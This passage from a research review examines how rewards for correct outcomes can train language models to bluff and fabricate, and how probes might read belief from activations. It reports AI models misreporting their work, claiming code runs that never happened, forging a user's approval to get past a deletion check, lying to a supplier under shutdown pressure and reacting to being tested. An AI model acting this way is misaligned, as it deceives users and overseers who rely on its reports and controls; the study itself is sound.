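At a pr/b of 3, both models found far more bugs but called about half of the correct functions buggy. With buggy and correct functions weighted equally, the Qwen model's verdicts were right 73% of the time before training, about 77% at a pr/b of 2, and 69% at 3. The researchers' honesty measure excludes correct functions, so a model that called everything buggy would score perfectly.

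A false accusation can also be a fabrication, since the model asserts that a function fails on an input where it works. The models learned to call correct functions "buggy", which earns nothing, because the same verdict earned so much on other functions. Each model had only one run at each ratio, so exactly where the harm begins is uncertain. On Datalog, where recognising a derivable puzzle earns more than a bluff, the effect was at most small.

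### Pay generously, then cut

The researchers propose starting with a generous reward for the honest verdict and reducing it once the model has improved:

1. Train with the checker at payoffs that put pr/b above 1.
2. Measure the trained model's new success rate, and cut r to the intended level once that rate times r/b is above 1.

In a test on the two-level puzzles, the researchers trained the model for 100 steps at a pr/b of 3, then cut the reward to a level that would have given a pr/b of 0.95 at the start of training. By then the success rate had risen to 0.866, so the actual ratio was 1.06. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps, without the deep fall seen in runs that used the lower reward from the beginning. Bluffs reappeared, reaching about 8% of answers on underivable puzzles, but then declined because attempts earned more.

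When they used the lottery for the generous phase, the success rate stayed at 0.76. After the same cut and a return to the checker, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. Checking during the generous phase therefore prevented a dip, although honesty recovered without it in this run. The three-level comparison described above also tests the schedule, with the earlier training as the generous phase. With that phase, the model's honesty never fell below 67% at any evaluation. Without it, honesty didn't survive in any run.

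These results are all on Datalog and come from one generously trained model at each difficulty level. The schedule may be harder to use on code. A pr/b of 3 did little harm to answers on derivable puzzles, but it made the code models flag correct functions as faulty, so a generous phase would need a lower ratio and might begin with a dip.

Arora and colleagues continuously adjusted the fallback reward in their fallback experiments to keep it at a fixed fraction of the model's current success rate. This produced useful behaviour in the maze, but in mathematics the model could still stop abstaining.

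### What the collapsed models still represent

A model that calls an underivable puzzle derivable may have lost the ability to tell the difference, in which case its answer could be an honest mistake. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the probe to distinguish derivable from underivable two-level puzzles using the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and it was 99% accurate. They then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

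The probe still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, but the scores of the underivable puzzles had moved towards "derivable". With its original cutoff, the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, much as the models now did in their answers. On the probe's scale, where a positive score means "derivable", the underivable puzzles averaged between −9 and −18 in models that stayed honest. In the collapsed models they averaged between +2 and +13, still well below the derivable puzzles at +22 to +27.

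Fresh probes trained on the collapsed models were also at least 97% accurate, but they may have found a new pattern that happens to predict the answer. The fixed probe is more informative because its accuracy shows that the original distinction remained along the same direction in the activations.

This makes it unlikely that the models had forgotten how the two kinds of puzzle differ. It is weaker evidence that they were lying, because a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use when it answers. The probe may also be measuring how strongly the model leans towards each verdict, which matched the truth almost perfectly before training. If training shifted the model towards "derivable" by a similar amount on every puzzle, the underivable ones would still score lower, even if the model had no separate belief that contradicted its answer.

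The code models had no such test. Before reinforcement learning, they missed about a third of the bugs, and some of those errors were probably honest mistakes. But the collapsed Qwen model called every buggy function correct, including functions like those it had caught before. Reinforcement learning must therefore have changed what it reported, what it looked for, or both.

### Larger models and less tidy tasks

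The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. The code and Datalog models gave their verdict before writing the proof or counterexample. A model that reasons first might look for a bug and report what it finds, so its verdict could depend more on the particular function and less on a general tendency to say "correct".

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on a more realistic version of the code task. The model judged solutions to competitive programming problems and could run its own tests. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model nearly stopped testing, going from 4.9 tool uses per program to less than one. Its accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could earn a high reward by rejecting most of them without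 a proper basis.

They then gave a reward of only 0.05 for a correct rejection on its own, and most of the full point for a counterexample that worked. With this reward, the model found working counterexamples for 63% of faulty programs, up from 41%, and its verdict accuracy on a separate test rose from 71% to 87%. They also tried adding a penalty for accepting faulty programs. On hard problems, this reduced the share of correct programs that the model accepted from 77% to 63%, a drop similar to the one caused by rewarding "buggy" verdicts too highly.

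These results suggest that rewarding evidence can work in larger models, but they don't test the threshold. Deng and colleagues checked "accepted" verdicts against the competitions' official tests, so a false acceptance was rewarded only when those tests missed the bug.

The threshold is also hard to apply outside tasks with two verdicts and known payoffs. When a coding assistant falsely says it ran the tests, for instance, the honest alternative might have been to run them, admit that it didn't, or leave the sentence out. A developer would have to estimate how each choice affects the reward for the whole answer before using a comparison like pr/b to predict what the assistant will learn.

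## What released models have been observed to do

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model repeatedly told testers that it had run code when it could not run any. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3, like the rest of its o-series, to reason at length before answering. The research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version and published the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025).

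### Invented code runs

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. The model gave a long number and said it had checked it with a program. When the user replied that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside the chat.

To find many such cases, the researchers had one language model play the user and try to draw out false claims about running code, and had another grade the transcripts. Because the researchers knew that no code had run, the grader could identify false claims without working out what o3 believed. They found that OpenAI's o-series models made these claims more often than its GPT-series models, which don't reason at length before they answer.

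Transluce suggests two ways in which outcome-based training could have caused this. One is the incentive to guess described earlier, since a model gets no reward for admitting that it can't do a task. The other is that imagining a tool may help a model reach the right answer more often, as when it works through a program as though a computer were executing it. Training would then reinforce the pretence along with the answer. This would fit the experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which a small model invented tools far more often after training that made it reason first.

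Other explanations don't depend on an outcome-based reward. People often write that they ran something, so pretraining already makes such sentences likely. o3 may also have had a code tool during much of its training and behaved the same way when the tool was missing. OpenAI's o-series models also lost their hidden reasoning between replies. When a user asked o3 how it had found an answer, it no longer had access to that reasoning, so it had to say so or make up an account.

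The lost reasoning explains the elaborate excuses better than it explains the first false claim. The missing tool more easily explains that claim. The lost reasoning could also explain part of the gap between the two series, since the GPT models had no hidden reasoning to lose, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward is the cause.

Some researchers would not call any of this lying. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, propose that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. On this view, the model mentioned a laptop because it was playing a helpful programmer, and it had no intention to deceive. That may well explain the claim, but the user did not know the model was playing a part. The claim is still a fabrication, even if the role-play view means it was not a lie.

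### Wrong answers and abstentions

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report released with them, reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts about people. o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions, about twice as often as the older o1 (16%), but it also answered more of them correctly (59% compared with 47%). The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%. o3 seems to have been more willing to answer than o1, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A reward for correct answers would encourage that, but other differences between the two models might also explain it.

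In the SimpleQA results described earlier, by contrast, the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more than o4-mini and made far fewer errors. When it answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. It gave almost as many right answers in total, so most of its abstentions probably replaced wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need to be large to identify what it can't answer. A small model with no Māori can say so, whereas one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

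Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests for several other kinds of falsehood. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards, and most of the honesty tests used Mythos 5. The model had to answer factual questions from memory, without a web search. The net score on each of four question sets is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

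Mythos 5 had a clearly higher net score than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on all four question sets because it got more answers right. But Opus 4.8 abstained more and gave fewer wrong answers on three of them, so a better net score can come with more false statements. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the next model, Mythos 5.1, abstained less than Mythos 5 on the AA-Omniscience question set. It gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score was about the same.

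These scores again combine honest mistakes with fabrications, because the Fable 5 card counts both wrong dates and made-up citations as factual hallucinations.

Some errors can't be checked against an answer key. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work when specialists used it in a biology exercise, according to a system card passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This could be sincere bad judgement or an unfounded claim, and a factual test would count neither as an error.

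### Missing tools and missing attachments

Fabrication is easier to identify when the model can't have a basis for its answer. Anthropic tests for this with two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. A reply counts as a hallucination if it leads the user to believe that a tool ran and makes up the output. In the other set, the user refers to something that isn't there, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation, and the honest reply is to ask for it.

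The table shows how often each model avoided inventing anything.

| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

Mythos 5 invented a result for 13% of the tool requests and made something up for 18% of the missing references. Anthropic built the set of tool requests from prompts on which an older model, Opus 4.6, had hallucinated, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. Anthropic relates the results to the model's performance on factual questions, saying that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, which helps when it has the information and leads to fabrication when it doesn't.

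An honest mistake is unlikely in these tests, because the model only has to notice what it has been given. A related test uses a command-line program that was not in the training data. The model must give the exact command from memory, so the only honest reply is that it doesn't know. Mythos 5 gave that reply every time, which seems to show that it can recognise this kind of ignorance even though it sometimes invents the contents of a missing file. Şenol and colleagues took the same approach with invented people.

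Anthropic also runs a broader audit, in which one model sets up thousands of scenarios and another judges how the tested model behaves. The judge gives separate scores for misrepresenting files or earlier messages, for claiming that unfinished work is complete, and for intentionally deceiving the user. Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models on the first two and about the same on intentional deception. Scoring these separately is useful, but the deception score depends on how the judge, another Claude model called Mythos 5, interprets the tested model's intentions.

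### Contradicting its own statements

Other tests compare a model's answers in different settings. In a test of false premises, Anthropic asks about something that doesn't exist, both directly (whether it exists) and indirectly (how people usually apply it). Anthropic counts a model as dishonest if it denies the thing exists when asked directly but explains how to apply it when asked indirectly, on the grounds that the model is accepting something it knows to be false. Opus 4.8 did best and Mythos 5 came second.

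This inference is reasonable but not certain. A model may have the right information but fail to use it when the wording changes, as with the errors Simhi and colleagues studied. The indirect question prompts the model to explain a method, not to check whether the method exists. Some of the contradictions may therefore be slips.

The MASK test described earlier has a similar design, but it puts the model under pressure to contradict its stated belief. On MASK's 904 public prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The drop came from cases where a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, steered it towards a false claim. The model went along with claims that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. Anthropic reports that, in its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claims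 were false but judged them "low-harm".

The evidence that the model knowingly said something false is much stronger here than for o3's laptop claim, because the model wrote that the claim was false before making it. But the role-play view is also stronger here, because the developer instructed the model to play the part. Whether the result is deceptive depends on whether the reader knows about those instructions.

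Anthropic doesn't accept an assigned role as an excuse for a model to deny being an AI. In one test, the system prompt casts Claude as a named human professional, such as a fertility counsellor. When the user asked whether they were talking to a person, Mythos 5 disclosed that it was an AI in 99% of cases. In a harder version, the instructions to stay in character are stronger and the user asks less direct questions, such as whether the counsellor can confirm their credentials or meet in person. Mythos 5 disclosed that it was an AI in 58% of these cases, and the other models in 48% to 71%. A model that answered the direct question honestly could therefore still mislead the user by answering less direct ones in character.

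A model can also lie to serve a goal it has been given. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business and told the model it would be shut down if it didn't maximise profits. The model told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted lower prices, but no such distributor existed. This is closer to Huan and colleagues' narrow definition of lying, because the false quote had an obvious purpose. But the model had recognised that it was in a simulation, so it may not have thought it was deceiving anyone.

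### Reports on the model's own work

The Fable 5 card tests whether a model is honest about failed coding work. The researchers took transcripts from earlier training runs in which tests had failed, a requested feature was missing, or the model had made a design decision without approval. In each case, the model in training then gave a misleading summary. The researchers removed that summary and asked the tested model to describe the work as its own. Some requests were neutral, and others began by congratulating the model on a great job. A summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failure.

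*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the card by the company Digital Applied, reports a dishonest summary rate of 4.6% for the new model, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes the new rate as slightly worse than Opus 4.8's. The transcripts were shorter than those of similar failures in real use, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 4.6% itself.

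A model can also fail this test through an honest mistake, by overlooking the failure. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no sharp line between ignoring a mistake and missing it, but argues that ignoring becomes the more likely explanation as models get better at spotting errors. It therefore treats failing the test as a possible sign of bad values as well as carelessness.

In a related test, a model noticed a problem but played it down. Two of 42 user records had no age, and an existing program counted those users as aged zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user. Mythos 5 left it in place. It honestly reported that the zeros made the average too low, but it called the calculation a "convention", which made a plain error sound deliberate.

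Anthropic also looks for false reports during reinforcement learning. A classifier compares the model's final account of its work with what it did. On a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.59% of Opus 4.6's attempts and 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's. The true rates are probably higher, since the classifier flags only clear contradictions. This measure fits the definition of fabrication well because the model's context normally contains the record of what it did.

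Omissions are much more common. In another test, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the project files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user. Such a reply may not be a fabrication, since it may contain no false statement, but it can mislead the user about how the model solved the task.

The Fable 5 card suggests that silence of this kind often isn't due to ignorance. In tasks where Claude models could come across restricted information, nearly all the models that did so admitted it when asked in a follow-up message. But when the instructions described using such information as cheating, every model became less likely to mention it in its main answer. OpenAI has made such follow-up requests part of training by rewarding a separate confession.

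Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found two cases in which the model invented a message from a user. In one, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete a job, and it passed the check by quoting an approval the user had never written. Deleting the job would have freed computing power for the experiment the model was working on. In the other, the model was counting unanswered alerts. It attributed the message "well done Claude!" to a user whose name it made up, and it reset the count.

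Both messages are fabrications, and a grader comparing them with the conversation would give them the same mark. But Anthropic classes the false approval as an attempt to get around a restriction and the false praise as erratic behaviour. They differ in what the model stood to gain, which is evidence about motive but doesn't prove that the model knew the approval was false. Such cases made up less than one in 10,000 of the replies that Anthropic monitored.

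Models also still report code runs that never happened. In a session with no tools for running code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second had won decisively "in my runs", though it had run neither. Unlike Transluce, Anthropic could examine the model's activations, and it translated them into words with a method whose output described the passage as invented. If that translation is accurate, the claim was a lie rather than an honest mistake.

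### Why the causes remain uncertain

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic used a similar analysis of Mythos 5.2's activations to look for cases in which awareness of being tested influenced a choice, and found signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, it is unclear whether a low rate of deception in the audit would carry over to ordinary use.

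Even an accurate rate wouldn't show which part of training produced it. Dishonest summaries fell from 65.2% to 4.6% between the two models, but the models differ in many ways besides their rewards. Anthropic also trains Claude to decline when it isn't confident and to avoid inventing facts or sources. We therefore can't tell how much rewards for correct outcomes contributed to the improvement or to the remaining fabrications.

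Anthropic did find one reward that encouraged a bad habit. Some training tasks showed Mythos 5.1 a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for getting past the screen by guessing common passwords. The model could have reported that it had no password. In new tasks with a login screen, it tried to guess the password every time, but so did every other Claude model in the comparison. Even this result therefore doesn't show how much the faulty tasks in Mythos 5.1's own training contributed.

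To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks and change only the scoring. The small-scale experiments described earlier do this, but the released models discussed here have no such comparison copy. Tülu 3 has copies from each training stage, but the tasks changed between stages along with the rewards, so either could have caused the final drop in abstention.

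## Reading belief from a model's internal activations

An outcome-only reward depends only on what a model writes, but researchers with access to the model can also examine the activations behind its answers. If the activations show which statements the model treats as true, researchers could use them to tell an honest mistake from a fabrication that earns the same score. Most attempts use linear probes, like the one that could still rank derivable puzzles above underivable ones after a model had learned to bluff.

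### How to build a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical procedure:

1. Collect labelled statements. One of their sets contains 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
2. Record the activations. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers for every fragment of the text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each list. The researchers pick one layer and record its numbers at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.
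3. Fit a direction. The training procedure looks for weights that give true statements high totals and false statements low ones.
4. Choose a cutoff, above which a statement counts as true.
5. Test the probe on statements it was not trained on, including ones about new topics or in new forms.

The fitted probe gives each statement a probability of being true:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · (h − m)

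Here h is the list of activations, m is the average of these lists over the training statements, w is the list of weights, and the dot stands for the probe's weighted sum. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, the natural cutoff, and a total of 2 gives 88%. If we picture each list of activations as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, w points from the false statements towards the true ones, and researchers call it a truth direction.

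The final step is essential because, with 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training sentences, some direction will almost always separate the training sentences, even if the labels are random. Success on new sentences of the same type is better evidence, but those sentences may share a pattern unrelated to truth.

### Truth, correctness and deception

Truth probes predict whether a statement is true, correctness probes predict whether the model's own answer is right, and deception probes predict whether the model is misleading someone. Researchers usually train deception probes on examples in which the model is prompted to be honest or dishonest.

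A correctness probe is trained on labels from an answer key, which an outcome-only reward also relies on, so a sincere wrong date and an invented wrong date get the same label. A deception probe might catch deliberate lies, but it may miss inventions that aren't meant to mislead. Comparing a truth probe's score for a statement with what the model asserted can help identify fabrication.

Suppose again that the politician's birthday is 12 May, and the model states without hedging that it is 3 July. An ideal probe, which measured how likely the model takes each statement to be, would give these scores:

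| How the answer arose | Score for "3 July" | Score for "12 May" |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the wrong date | High | Low |
| The model had no date and made one up | Low | Low |
| The model had the right date but gave another | Low | High |

The invented date scores low because, given the model's information, it has about a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A low score for a confident claim would be a warning sign, and the scores of other dates would help show whether the model had stored the right date. Even an ideal probe of this kind couldn't distinguish a lie from a slip, because the stored date may not have affected the answer.

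A probe can also predict what the model is about to say, which is easy to mistake for what it believes. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements "True" or "False" and told them to be truthful, to be deceptive, or neither. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama-3.1-8B judged 10% of simple statements correctly, compared with 97% under the neutral one. Probes could predict the model's upcoming verdict under all three instructions, so when the model was about to lie, an accurate probe predicted the lie. Long and colleagues suggest that the factual information survives and that later layers reverse the verdict, but they acknowledge that their probes can't prove this.

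### Why a model might represent truth

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without using any labels. Because a statement and its negation can't both be true, they searched for a direction that classified one as true and the other as false. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then trained probes on labelled sentences about simple facts. According to Poulis and colleagues, the directions Marks and Tegmark found also worked on other topics and sentence structures, and came from activations that influenced the model's output.

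*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models trained to predict text keep track of truth, even though the text contains many falsehoods, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of labelled news articles, about 2% of the events mentioned had certainly not happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the text better by assigning more probability to others.

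They tested this idea in a very small model. Each training example contained two facts, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. In a share ρ of the examples both facts were correct, and in the rest the researchers replaced both answers with random ones. A model that uses the first fact to work out which kind of example it is reading can predict the second answer better. When there are many possible answers, the average saving in bits is

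H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit if half of the examples are correct and only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the model learned to separate true from false examples. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not separate the two kinds until about batch 7,500.

The small model compares the answer it has memorised with the one in the text. Their contributions to the activations largely cancel out if the answers match, and leave a larger remainder if they differ. A later step rescales the activations, which turns this difference in size into one that a linear probe can detect. The rescaling also makes the model more confident in its memorised facts after a true statement than after a false one.

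Llama-3-8B behaved similarly. It assigned less than a quarter as much probability to the correct answer for the next item after two false sentences as after two true ones. Pushing its activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, and real models may use others.

In this account, a statement is "true" if it agrees with what the model has memorised, usually whatever appeared most often in training. If the training text mostly gave the politician's birthday as 3 July, that date would count as true.

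### Limits of truth directions

A probe may work well on one kind of sentence and fail on a similar kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues could separate true and false sentences about city locations almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, when the same probes were tested on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", they almost always scored false sentences above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. The probes seem to have detected whether the city and the country belonged together, and a negated sentence is true when they don't.

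The problem with negated sentences disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses for negated sentences explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. By layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse explained more. Studies that examine a single layer can therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the layer.

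Probes did worse on claims that need several steps. Some sentences stated how many cities on a list were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the longer lists, but mostly along a different direction from the one that worked for the shorter lists. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

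The truth directions also changed with the wording of the request. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones.

These results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may have more stable directions. For now, a truth probe seems more promising for checking a claim about someone's birthday than a coding assistant's claim that a program passed every test, because the latter depends on combining many results. Poulis and colleagues also studied only statements the models read, but a probe has to work on statements the model makes to detect fabrication.

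### Lie detectors tested on role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer about 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who would get the question wrong, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from *1984*. As a conspiracy theorist, for example, a model said that the government had faked the Moon landing.

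They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant. Those who see chatbots as playing characters might not call this lying, since the character believes the claim. But the definition is useful for testing whether a probe can recover the assistant's view while the model is saying something else.

The researchers tested eight existing probes, a version of one of them adapted to chat, and a new probe of their own. In the first test, the true answers followed the ordinary prompt and the false ones followed the character prompt, so a probe could do well just by recognising the prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character prompt. A separate test compared true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. For instance, when the instruction was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the researchers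 compared "(13)", the right answer in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", a wrong answer in the right ones.

The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements on their own | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
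| True and false statements in the assistant's replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Several probes that did well in the first test failed the second. On the obedience test, every existing probe but one rated the obedient falsehoods as more truthful, and the exception gave inverted scores on some of the other tests. This is a serious weakness in a lie detector because a lie can also be obedient, as when a user asks a coding assistant to confirm that the code passed its tests and the assistant falsely confirms it.

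The first two rows show how much the format of a probe's training data matters. Both probes were trained on the same facts, but one used bare sentences and the other used those sentences as the assistant's own replies. The second was much better at classifying what the model said in a chat.

The new probe was also trained on simple facts, but its training data included questions where the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. The true answer to those questions was the disobedient one, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting obedience. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. Its scores of at least 0.90 on both character tests, across all three models, are more impressive because its training included no role-play.

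Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt.

This experiment also excludes honest mistakes. The researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so in the remaining data the model's belief always matched the truth. The results can't show whether the new probe would follow the model's belief or the truth if the model were sincerely mistaken.

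### Detecting wrong answers

Correctness probes can also pick up misleading cues. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, for example, a probe can learn to measure length. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and having the probe predict whether the added word was correct. They put "True" after half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so neither the answer's style nor the added word was enough on its own to predict the label.

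They trained probes, which were small neural networks, on TriviaQA answers from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, then tested them on two other sets of questions without retraining. The probes scored AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. Conventional probes, trained to label answers simply as right or wrong, did better on TriviaQA for two of the three models but worse in five of the six tests on new questions, which suggests that the conventional probes relied partly on quirks of TriviaQA. However, the two kinds of probe also used activations from different points in the text, so the added words may not explain the whole difference.

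On TriviaQA, the small networks scored 0.69 to 0.76, compared with 0.61 to 0.71 for the best linear probes. So some of the information about correctness may not lie along a single direction.

A correctness probe that detected only a model's beliefs could never be perfect. A model that sincerely believes the date is 3 July may have nothing in its activations to suggest that the date is wrong. The errors such a probe misses could include many honest mistakes, but they could also be errors that the probe is too weak to detect.

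It is also unclear whether correctness probes detect anything private about a model's knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes using that model's activations did no better than probes using another model's. Ashuach and colleagues suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any private information. A probe could then succeed by recognising easy questions.

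### Models trained on wrong answers

Researchers can also train a model to give false answers. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to a set of questions and the other on plausible wrong answers.

Probes distinguished the two versions' activations almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. They also scored 0.91 to 1.00 on exam questions from another collection. But when Zolfaghari reworded the original questions without changing their meaning, the scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. A probe that detected honesty should have kept working after the rewording.

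A control experiment showed that the near-perfect scores could be misleading. Zolfaghari trained two more copies of each model on random sets of examples that had nothing to do with honesty, and probes could tell these copies apart almost perfectly too. The directions that separated them had little in common with the original ones, so the general effect of training doesn't explain the whole result. But anyone who compares a model before and after reinforcement learning needs a similar control, since a newly trained probe may detect only that the model has changed.

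Zolfaghari avoids calling this lying. A model trained to give wrong answers may still represent the right ones, in which case it would be lying, or it may have learned to treat the wrong ones as true, in which case it would be making an honest mistake. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases.

### Truth or something that accompanies it

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that early truth probes failed on negated sentences. They also argued that even if models have beliefs, a truth probe may detect some other property that usually accompanies truth. For example, true sentences about capital cities also tend to be widely believed and to appear in encyclopaedias. Burns and colleagues' consistency requirement doesn't rule out such properties, because if a statement is widely believed, its negation usually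 isn't.

The results on obedience support the objection, and so does a study of correctness probes. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that these probes mostly measure the probability the model assigns to an answer. They trained some probes on questions where the model preferred the right answer and others on questions where it preferred a wrong one, always labelling the right answer "correct". In all 12 combinations of model and test, the first group picked the right answer on new questions more often than a baseline based on the model's output probabilities, and the second group picked it less often than that baseline.

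They then trained probes using only wrong answers, teaching them to pick whichever wrong answer the model assigned a higher probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, such a probe still chose the right answer to 78% of science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. It had never been trained on a right answer, so it must have relied on something else, probably the model's own preference.

One reply to Levinstein and Herrmann is to build training data that separates truth from the features that usually accompany it, as von Klinski and colleagues and Bhandari and colleagues did. This can rule out particular explanations, such as obedience or answer length, but only those that somebody has thought of.

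Another test is to change the activations. If pushing them along a truth direction makes a model answer more truthfully, the direction's link to truth is probably more than a coincidence. The experiment on Llama-3-8B gives some support for this. But when Yu and colleagues pushed a model in a direction meant to favour right answers, the push favoured wrong answers on questions where the model had already preferred them. Zolfaghari found no reliable effect, and strong pushes often made the models produce gibberish.

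The objection is also less damaging if the aim is to detect belief. A probe that tracks how probable a model rates a statement may be a good guide to the model's own information, even if it is a poor guide to the world. But a model can be likely to output a statement without representing it as likely to be true. If training has taught a model to bluff, the bluff becomes the probable answer, and a probe that measures only the probability of the output would rate it as sincere.

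At least for easy facts, it seems possible to separate whether an answer is true from how probable the model finds it. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues showed a model a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made the next wrong answer more probable than the right one. The two existing probes trained on true and false statements still rated the right answers as more truthful, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 1.00. Most of the other probes scored between 0.40 and 0.79.

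### When a model believes something false

A probe that detects belief should give a false belief the same score as a true one. If the model compares a statement with its memory, as in the toy model, a wrong date it learned matches as well as a right one. The model has no separate record of which memories are wrong.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this in real models. It distinguishes false answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from false answers that don't. The activations for the first kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for the second kind formed separate clusters that were easy to detect. The paper concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true.

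The first kind of false answer goes undetected, which is a failure for anyone trying to catch every error but would help separate honest mistakes from fabrications. The politician's wrongly learned birthday should look like recalled knowledge, while the invented one should not. A developer could then penalise confident answers that lack any sign of recall without penalising honest mistakes.

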